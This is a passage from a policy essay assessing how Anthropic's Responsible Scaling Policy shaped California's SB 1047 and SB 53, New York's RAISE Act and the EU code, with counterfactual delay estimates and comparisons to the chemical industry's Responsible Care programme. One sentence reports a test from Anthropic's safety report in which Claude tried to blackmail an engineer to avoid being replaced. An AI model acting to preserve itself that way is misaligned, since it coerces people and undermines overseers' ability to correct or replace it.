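Companies can revise their frameworks at any time, so Anthropic's influence on a rival may last only until the rival's next revision. A law is harder to change and also covers companies that never volunteered. California's legislature confirmed part of Anthropic's claim when it wrote in SB 53, a 2025 law, that leading developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. But it credited the developers as a group, and the senator behind the law had proposed something similar before Anthropic published the RSP.

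### A bill that came before the RSP

On 13 September 2023, six days before the RSP appeared, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 294. It was an "intent bill", which California legislators use to start a discussion when it is too late in the year to pass anything. His office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that AI companies would have to "practice responsible scaling".

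Developers of the most advanced models would tell the state which dangers they were testing for, how they planned to improve the tests, and what they would do if they saw warning signs. They would also explain when they would consider it dangerous to give a model unpredictable new abilities. A reviewing body would assess these plans and audit companies where necessary. The plans would contain the core of an if-then commitment, with each company choosing both the conditions and its responses to them.

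Wiener had consulted ARC, then METR's parent organisation, and ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the bill in the press release. The RSP and California's first bill therefore shared an adviser. Wiener had also consulted people in industry, possibly including Anthropic, but the published RSP can't have given him the idea. Company frameworks could still have made the idea easier to turn into law.

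### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's next attempt, introduced in February 2024, was much more detailed. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a "safety and security protocol".

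The protocol had to describe tests for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to describe safeguards, the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance. Most of METR's nine common elements have a counterpart in these requirements.

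SB 1047 went well beyond the frameworks in two ways. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and companies could not have revised this ban as they could their own promises about releases. It would also have required an independent audit every year from 2026.

When the bill passed the State Assembly by 49 votes to 15, Wiener said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He had a reason to say so, since a bill sounds more modest if companies have already agreed to its contents. The discussion of risk management in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis covers the Asilomar principles of 2017, a federal risk management framework and two open letters about AI risk, but does not mention company frameworks.

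In one letter about the bill, Anthropic called the protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to its own RSP, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's FSF and Magic's policy. In August, Anthropic (2024) argued that the bill would improve on voluntary policies because some companies still had none, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results.

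Anthropic also helped narrow the bill. In July 2024 it asked legislators to limit the state's power to act before a model had caused harm, and they made some of the changes it wanted. OpenAI had a similar framework but opposed the bill altogether, so having a framework evidently did not make a company willing to be legally required to have one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of the models it covered. But he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". California's next bill kept the idea of a compulsory framework but dropped the ban on risky releases.

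### SB 53 and what its authors say about its source

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and others check what they disclose. Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to put the group's ideas into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

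California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, outside assessment, internal governance and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

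The legislature wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. This is the best official evidence that company frameworks shaped a law, because the legislature cited existing practice as part of its reason for acting. Wiener's office said in *What They Are Saying* that the bill would codify voluntary commitments made by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Encode AI, one of its sponsors, described the bill similarly.

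None of this is specific to Anthropic. The law also lacks the RSP's most distinctive features, such as numbered safety levels and retesting after a fourfold increase in computing power. It allows thresholds to have several tiers, which fits OpenAI's High and Critical ratings as well as Anthropic's levels. California's bar for catastrophe, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, is far lower than the RSP's was and closer to the figures xAI chose.

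California's law also treats marginal risk more strictly than some companies do. It excludes dangers from information that people could find in sources other than foundation models. A company therefore can't dismiss the danger of its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same ones. Google's framework could allow that kind of argument.

Companies also influenced the law through the evidence they published. The expert group found that companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories", according to Wiener's office. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a test from Anthropic's safety report in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It also cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which came out six months before the RSP, so companies were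 producing some of this evidence without a framework.

Anthropic also exerted influence by supporting SB 53, and it is the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, the company argued that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many rivals already did, and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, thereby promoting a law based on frameworks while discouraging one with stricter requirements.

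### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill required safety frameworks and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating major changes. Andrews writes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final law "tracks closely with elements of" California's, and quotes a statement that it "builds on California's recently adopted framework".

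The changes to New York's RAISE Act mostly removed duties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists outside audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions removed. The final law also dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, with lower fines than in the original proposal. Large developers must have a frontier AI framework and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

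*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new state office will have the power to make rules under the law, so New York could later require more than the text does now. California has no office with this power. Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

If the RSP influenced New York's final text, it probably did so through California's law. The negotiators were aligning the two states' laws, which didn't require consulting a company's policy.

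### The European code

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

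A signatory must write a "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the EU's AI Office. In the framework, the signatory must define tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and say which safeguards it expects to need at each tier. It must also protect model weights, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report on each model. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable.

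The chapter looks a lot like a company framework, and its drafters knew what companies were doing. The AI Act required the AI Office to take account of "international approaches", which by then included the Seoul commitments, and AI developers commented on drafts alongside researchers and civil society groups. But the chapter does not credit the RSP, and the same structure could have come from METR's proposal or the Seoul commitments. The evidence of Anthropic's influence is weaker here than in California, where the legislature at least named company practice as a starting point.

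The EU code may also have influenced company frameworks. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published the final code. Google may have planned the change earlier, but by then any similarity between frameworks could have come from regulators.

The California and New York laws require developers to publish their frameworks. Anthropic describes the EU code as also requiring developers "to create and publish" frameworks, but under the code, developers give their plans privately to a government agency. Wiener's office pointed this out when it promoted California's SB 53 as more public than the code. The code calls for published summaries only where they help to assess or reduce risk.

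### What did not carry over

Karnofsky said in February 2026 that much of the most promising regulation amounts to requiring companies to have something like an RSP. He did not think any government had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He explained that it is much easier for regulators to require what companies already do.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU code |
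|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Tests for unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company describes its own | The company sets its own risk tiers |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The company describes its own | Enough to keep risk acceptable |
| Security for model weights | Protection that matches the risk, including from highly skilled attackers | The company describes its practices | Protection that meets a stated security goal |
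| Stopping | No release at unreasonable risk, and written conditions for a full shutdown | No requirement | No going ahead unless the company finds the risk acceptable |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | The company describes how it uses third parties | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The two state laws fit Karnofsky's description. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could satisfy the law with a weak framework, as long as it followed that framework. The EU code is a partial exception because its signatories commit not to proceed when risk is unacceptable. But each company still decides what risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can question that decision.

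His explanation is weaker, though it does fit the fact that California's law omits pauses, if "what companies already do" means their conduct and not their promises. Most frameworks contained conditions for halting development, but companies had almost no record of acting on them, and California's legislators left these conditions out of the topics a framework must cover.

SB 53 also created duties that most companies had not taken on voluntarily. Companies must report incidents to the state, send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. These duties burden a company less than delaying a model would. Legislators may therefore care at least as much about the burden on companies as about whether any of them already do what the law would require.

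The audit requirement in SB 53 shows how much the law's content depended on politics. An earlier version of the bill required yearly audits from 2030, a date the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

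California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which would have required audits and banned risky releases, but the governor vetoed it. Karnofsky's rule describes the laws that were enacted better than what legislators were willing to vote for.

In September 2026, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws went back to asking for voluntary action. Their joint statement, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, urged leading companies to agree to a slowdown that the state laws gave them no way to order. The companies would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with independent checks.

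### Little sign of influence on standards bodies

Standards bodies write technical rules that companies can follow voluntarily and that laws sometimes adopt. The evidence that company frameworks influenced them is thin.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the main American standard, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, before the RSP existed, so the RSP can't have influenced it. The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023, after years of drafting. It sets general requirements for policies, responsibilities and reviews, but does not tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

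NIST's July 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models is a better candidate for a standard shaped by company frameworks. It advises developers to plan for misuse risks in advance, protect models from theft and make sure the risk is under control before release. Three leading companies had already published frameworks with similar advice, but METR and the British government had published similar advice too, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that the companies influenced NIST.

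The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have concentrated on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, which the AI Act regulates separately from frontier models. The Act allows a future European standard to replace the code as a way to show compliance. Its drafters would probably start from the code, and any influence from the RSP would be very hard to isolate.

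SB 53 could let company practices become standards more directly. The law requires each covered company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If large developers agree on a practice through the Frontier Model Forum, every covered company will have to explain how it deals with that practice, even if no standards body endorses it.

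### How California's law is working

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined the law's implementation a year after it passed. The report describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy and credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. But California still has to make basic decisions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

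The law's effect will depend largely on how much detail California requires. If officials accept a general description of a company's thresholds, the law will mainly have made a common practice compulsory. If they expect enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company kept its commitments, the law could require more than many voluntary frameworks did. Singer and colleagues think California also needs a response to AI that automates its own development and more capacity to evaluate models. The state's first yearly summary of safety incidents is not due until 2027.

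Several people who worked on the report have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's expert group, is now at Anthropic. Another contributor has joined OpenAI, and a third works for the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves show how few people work on the subject, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea came from a company, an evaluator or the state. Because the moves came after the work on the report, they aren't evidence that companies wrote the recommendations.

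Anthropic and OpenAI wrote compliance documents that separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own frontier AI framework, so a company has a reason to put ambitious promises somewhere else.

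Promises in the RSP still have some legal weight, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the law would not have prevented Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause. A company can make significant changes even to its compliance document, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

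### Federal proposals

The United States still has no federal law of this kind, and the Trump administration has resisted state ones. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that President Trump issued an executive order to challenge burdensome state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

In November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and slower frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals go well beyond SB 53 and include much of what SB 1047's opponents had fought.

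Amodei said Anthropic had begun following the proposed law voluntarily, citing its embedded evaluators and other recent steps. This strategy has not yet produced a law, but it is sensible if Karnofsky is right about regulators, because legislators can now point to a large company that already does some of these things.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company would shape the rules to suit itself. The state laws give that charge only limited support, because they put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. Business groups complained that SB 53 left out small developers of powerful models. But Anthropic does benefit when the law requires its rivals to do what it already does.

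### What compulsory publication does to the evidence

If a large American developer publishes its first framework in 2027, it would almost certainly have done so whether it admired Anthropic's example or only wanted to avoid a fine. The publication would therefore be almost no evidence for one explanation over the other. The same applies to any content the law requires, such as a section on internal use.

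Even before the laws took effect, they made it harder to tell whether companies were adopting safety practices voluntarily. By mid-2025, companies could see SB 53 and the European code coming and had strong reason to prepare. Frameworks from 2023 and 2024 are therefore much better evidence of voluntary influence than later ones.

Some later evidence is still useful. SB 53 does not require a company to say when it would stop developing a model, so a new promise to stop under stated conditions would need another explanation, at least if the company has not signed the European code. Companies too small for the law's main duties can still choose whether to write a framework. If a company keeps updating a voluntary policy alongside its compliance document, the differences show what it is willing to promise without a legal duty.

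The law requiring companies to publish frameworks may itself be partly a result of the first voluntary ones. If Anthropic's RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish theirs, and their example helped governments secure the Seoul commitments, then the RSP contributed to the "industry best practice" that California's legislature cited. It would then deserve some credit even for a framework that a reluctant company publishes only because the law requires it. But several of these steps are uncertain, and Wiener was already asking for responsible scaling before the RSP was published.

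## Estimating what would have happened without them

Any estimate of the frameworks' effect depends on which event is assumed not to have happened. If Anthropic had not published its framework, rivals would have lacked that example. If METR had not come up with the idea, Anthropic might have had nothing to publish. If there had been no voluntary frameworks at all, governments would have had no company practice to build on, and the people who worked on the frameworks would have spent their time on something else.

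### Three counterfactuals

In the first counterfactual, Anthropic does not publish the RSP in September 2023, but everything before that date stays the same. METR still publishes its proposal a week later, and Britain still asks companies for their safety policies. Anthropic might then put the RSP in its reply to Britain, in which case rivals would see it only 38 days later than they did. In a more informative version, Anthropic publishes nothing until the Seoul commitments require it to, so its rivals have no example from it in 2023 or 2024.

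The second counterfactual removes METR's idea, which is a bigger change because the RSP drew on the METR team's work. METR may also have influenced the British request and California's first bill, so those might have been different too. Some version of the idea might still have emerged, because OpenAI and Microsoft had already agreed on capability thresholds for their joint release reviews in 2021.

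In the third scenario, no company publishes a framework voluntarily. This is the right comparison for judging whether voluntary frameworks as a whole were worth the effort, because it includes what their supporters would have done instead.

The effects of removing the RSP and METR's proposal can't be estimated separately and then added together. Suppose either document alone would have been enough to make OpenAI publish in December 2023. Removing only one would then change nothing, while removing both might delay OpenAI by more than a year. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If OpenAI instead needed both documents, removing either one would cause the full delay, so Anthropic and METR could each claim all the credit for preventing it.

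### How many months the RSP could have gained

OpenAI published its beta framework on 18 December 2023. If it would otherwise have waited for the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, the deadline under the Seoul commitments, its framework came almost 14 months early. If OpenAI had already planned to publish in December, the framework came no earlier than it would have anyway. OpenAI might also have waited until just before the Seoul summit, as Google DeepMind did, in which case its framework came five months early.

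Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, at most just under nine months sooner than it would have without the earlier frameworks. An effect near that maximum is less plausible than it is for OpenAI, because Google DeepMind already had a team exploring safety frameworks in October 2023, and that team would have had to take another 16 months to produce one.

The evidence from timing left three explanations for OpenAI's decision about equally plausible: Anthropic's example, METR's advice, and OpenAI's own plans. If each has a one-in-three chance of being the sole cause, and OpenAI would have waited for the deadline without that cause, then removing the RSP would have delayed OpenAI by an average of 14 × 1/3, or about 4.7 months. Removing METR's idea, and the RSP with it, would have delayed OpenAI by an average of 14 × 2/3, or about 9.3 months. The same odds give average delays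 of three and six months for Google DeepMind.

These odds are illustrative, and the causes probably worked together. But in this calculation METR's idea gets credit for twice as many months as Anthropic's publication on the same evidence, so the choice of counterfactual matters.

Publishing early also matters less if no model triggers the framework in the meantime. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025, and Google DeepMind took extra precautions for Deep Think that August. Both steps came after the Paris deadline in February 2025, so a framework published then would have been in place. Publishing earlier may still have given staff useful practice at testing models, and it gave governments examples to cite.

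### If the Seoul commitments depended on the early frameworks

All of these figures depend on the assumption that governments would have secured the Seoul commitments even without the early frameworks. If they could not have, there would have been no February 2025 deadline either. The next firm date is January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect.

| What happens without the RSP | OpenAI's delay | Google DeepMind's delay | Delay for the seven companies that published in early 2025 |
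|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' own plans lead to the same dates | None | None | None |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind wait for the Paris deadline | About 14 months | About 9 months | None |
| There are no Seoul commitments, and companies wait for California's law | About 24 months | About 19 months | About 11 months each, if the law covers them |
| There is no California law either | No clear limit | No clear limit | No clear limit |

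The Seoul commitments may not have depended on the RSP. The White House had obtained promises from seven companies in July 2023, before any of them had a framework. Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, was already asking companies to set danger thresholds that October. But three leading developers had already written frameworks, so they could sign at Seoul without promising much that was new to them. Without those frameworks, they might have held out for a vaguer promise or a later deadline.

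Suppose that if the RSP's absence had kept OpenAI and Google DeepMind from publishing, there is a one-in-four chance that the commitments would have failed. OpenAI's average delay in that case rises from 14 months to about 16.5. Multiplying by the one-in-three chance that the RSP was the cause gives an expected delay of 5.5 months, less than a month more than before.

The change is larger for the rest of the industry. Each of the seven companies that published in early 2025 now has an average delay of almost a month (11 × 1/4 × 1/3), which adds up to more than six months across all seven. A small influence on a government agreement can matter as much as a direct influence on one rival, because the agreement reaches so many companies. This total is probably too high, since California's law might not cover the smaller and foreign companies. But without a law that covered them, some of those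 companies might never have published at all, and that effect can't be measured in months of delay.

The scenario in the last row of the table is the least likely. Wiener introduced his first bill before the RSP appeared, and SB 1047 followed when only Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks. California's legislators evidently did not need an industry-wide practice to start writing a law, though having one may have helped SB 53 win the governor's signature.

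### What Responsible Care did to pollution

Counting months measures only when companies published their frameworks. Older industries have longer records of what happens after companies adopt a voluntary code, and economists have studied the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, in particular detail.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the American version in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, though it had never done so by the time researchers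 first tested the programme.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. American plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so the study did not have to rely on the programme's own claims about its members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same part of the industry.

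Members did not improve faster than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. Some estimates showed members falling behind, but that result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

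The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at that total could easily have credited Responsible Care for the drop. One could make the same mistake with AI companies, whose safeguards have improved since 2023 for several reasons besides their frameworks.

King and Lenox also found that larger, better-known and dirtier firms were more likely to join. Dirtier firms had more to gain from the good reputation that membership brought. Selection seems to have worked in the opposite direction for the White House commitments on AI, because the first companies to sign were probably better prepared than those that signed later. Selection can therefore make a voluntary programme look worse or better than it is.

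The programme may also have affected non-members. King and Lenox suggest that it could have drawn outside attention to firms that had not joined, and so pushed them to clean up. If so, comparing members with non-members misses part of its effect. An AI company without a framework could feel similar pressure when journalists or customers ask why it has none.

### Better results for accidents

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different outcome, accidents. They followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. To account for firms choosing whether to join, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made a firm more likely to join but which they assumed did not directly affect accidents at its plants.

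This method produced an estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year. The estimated effect therefore depends heavily on how researchers account for the choice to join.

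The programme may have worked better on accidents because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, voluntary frameworks should be better at preventing AI failures that embarrass or disrupt the developer than at preventing dangers that mainly threaten outsiders and are hard to trace to one company.

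The chemical industry later made third-party certification compulsory, starting in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. These results are a warning for the six AI companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors, since an auditor can find a problem without having any power to make the company fix it.

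In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes rely on both clear, impartial checks and pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

The American nuclear industry had both. King and Lenox write that its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could share its assessments with the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They cite Joseph Rees, who considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Government regulation also limited competition between the plants' owners, so a company had less to lose by being careful.

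### A voluntary standard that spread

Responsible Care attracted far more imitators than the RSP has so far. It began in Canada in the mid-1980s, and by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Other industries, including electricity, based their own programmes on it.

Yet the American version, one of the best-known copies, did not make its members cut pollution faster. Counting adopters would have been a very misleading way to measure what the standard achieved.

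The spread of Responsible Care also had a common cause, which was distrust of chemical companies in many countries after Bhopal. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. If distrust reliably produces such codes, AI companies would probably have written some kind of safety code in 2023 or 2024 even without Anthropic. This makes the lower estimates of the months gained more plausible.

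Companies also had a reason to want a code whether or not it changed their conduct. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. The code seems to have helped protect companies from each other's mistakes. AI companies may also share a reputation, so an accident at one could hurt them all.

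### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three problems with self-regulation in the chemical industry. Bad performers may join to improve their image, members may not do what they promised, and companies that stay out may still benefit from the industry's better reputation. Frontier safety frameworks are exposed to the same problems because each company writes its own policy and checks its own compliance.

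The comparison is weaker on size. Responsible Care had 130 to 160 member firms during King and Lenox's study, and well over a thousand non-members to compare them with. Only twelve AI companies have published frameworks. With so few, one chief executive's decisions can change the whole pattern, but journalists, evaluators and rival employees can also watch every member more easily. In this respect AI is closer to nuclear power, although AI companies compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators did.

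The bigger difference is that outsiders can measure less about AI companies. Chemical plants had to report their emissions every year, starting before the American programme existed, so researchers could compare conduct before and after it began. Nobody has a similar record for AI models. Severe AI disasters are also rare or have not happened yet, so researchers who studied outcomes could not distinguish a safe company from a lucky one. They would have to measure safeguards or smaller incidents instead.

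Responsible Care is therefore a useful guide to what voluntary codes can do without enforcement, which the AI frameworks lacked until 2025. It is less useful for the period since California began requiring companies to follow the frameworks they publish. The nuclear example suggests that a regulator can make self-regulation more effective, but California's officials cannot stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

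### What else the same effort could have bought

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the more important loss was what people could have done instead. In the discussion of Karnofsky's February 2026 post, he argued that the AI safety community had to choose in 2023 between trying to convince governments that AI was progressing too fast and needed direct limits, and asking companies and governments to agree to act later if models reached certain capabilities.

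Habryka estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and funding moved into the second plan. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would supply the tests (the "if"), and people inside companies and governments would negotiate what companies had to do in response (the "then"). He wrote that "if-then commitments are dead", because he thinks the tests never gave clear answers and almost nobody accepted a binding promise to stop.

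He never considered a sudden pause in 2023 feasible and was not proposing one. His alternatives included developer liability for harm, limits on data centre construction, taxes on AI chips, and extensive audits. He also wanted more people to tell policymakers plainly that AI could threaten human survival. In his experience, people who took the argument seriously came to want superintelligence prevented and then found their own reasons to support regulation.

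Karnofsky replied that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped, but that this counted even more against people asking for immediate limits, for which he had seen "roughly no" appetite. Laws based on testing and transparency had at least passed, and he thought testing for dangers and adding matching safeguards had significantly changed what companies did. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original RSP implied, because the earlier pause would have lost years of useful safety research and provided almost no protection.

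They also disagreed about how many people the frameworks had diverted. Karnofsky pointed out that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and that evaluations have other uses. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that only two or three of its current employees had been doing full-time technical safety work before they joined. Another commenter listed fourteen METR staff, including Barnes, who had been involved in AI safety for years. Barnes accepted that an earlier wording had overstated her claim, but said that many on the list had come from non-technical or part-time work. This did not persuade Habryka, who thinks the community is shorter of organisers and communicators than of technical researchers.

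Habryka first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the RSP, but on reflection said the RSP was probably responsible for 15% to 20% of the work there. That is still substantial effort, but some of the work, such as better security, would have been valuable under either plan.

SB 1047 shows why it is hard to say which plan had more political support. Habryka called the bill the closest that direct regulation came to success, and said it didn't depend on evaluations. But the bill both banned unreasonably risky releases and required tests and safety protocols much like those in the companies' frameworks. Habryka and Karnofsky can therefore both cite its progress through the legislature as evidence of support for their plans, though the governor's veto weakens either case.

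The lack of political appetite is also not a full answer to Habryka, because appetite depends partly on what people ask for. If most of the experts legislators consulted in 2023 recommended conditional commitments, legislators would have had less reason to consider anything stronger. One commenter told Karnofsky that frontier developers have a responsibility to build political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Another had campaigned for a conditional treaty and would gladly have backed an unconditional pause, but saw no appetite for either. That commenter still thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to raising public awareness.

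The dispute depends on how much a binding limit on AI development would have been worth compared with the voluntary frameworks, and how much direct advocacy would have raised the chance of getting one. If a limit would have been worth 20 times as much as everything the frameworks achieved, moving the effort into advocacy would have been better as long as it raised that chance by more than 5 percentage points. If a limit would have been worth only twice as much, the chance would have had to rise by more than 50 points. Habryka thinks the frameworks achieved very little, so even a small increase would be enough for him. Karnofsky thinks they achieved a good deal and doubts that more advocacy would have helped much.

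Habryka and Karnofsky could both cite events since February. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for help with slowing development, and in November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. Habryka could argue that direct limits were never as unrealistic as people claimed. But the requests followed rapid progress in automated AI research, and Amodei's call for a slowdown also followed the attack on Hugging Face. Karnofsky could reply that the same requests would have failed in 2023, before either had happened.

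### A catalyst that many people misunderstood

Some critics accept that the RSP was influential but object to how Anthropic presented it. In the months before the Paris summit, one LessWrong reviewer called it "likely a substantial catalyst" for the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the Seoul commitments and SB 1047, but thought Anthropic had misled people, at least in the AI safety community. Anthropic had written that the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety work fell behind. The reviewer thought this might be technically true, but did not expect that Anthropic would pause and wait for sufficient safeguards. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic dropped the commitment about a year later.

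The reviewer's two points suggest another counterfactual, in which Anthropic published the same thresholds and safeguards in 2023 but said plainly that it might not pause if its rivals continued. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have borrowed about as much from that document, since they took the RSP's structure and some of its details but wrote their own rules about stopping. People who worked on company commitments because they believed Anthropic had bound itself might have chosen other work. If so, part of the lost opportunity that Habryka describes came from how Anthropic and its staff presented the RSP, and the company could have avoided that part without losing much influence on rivals.
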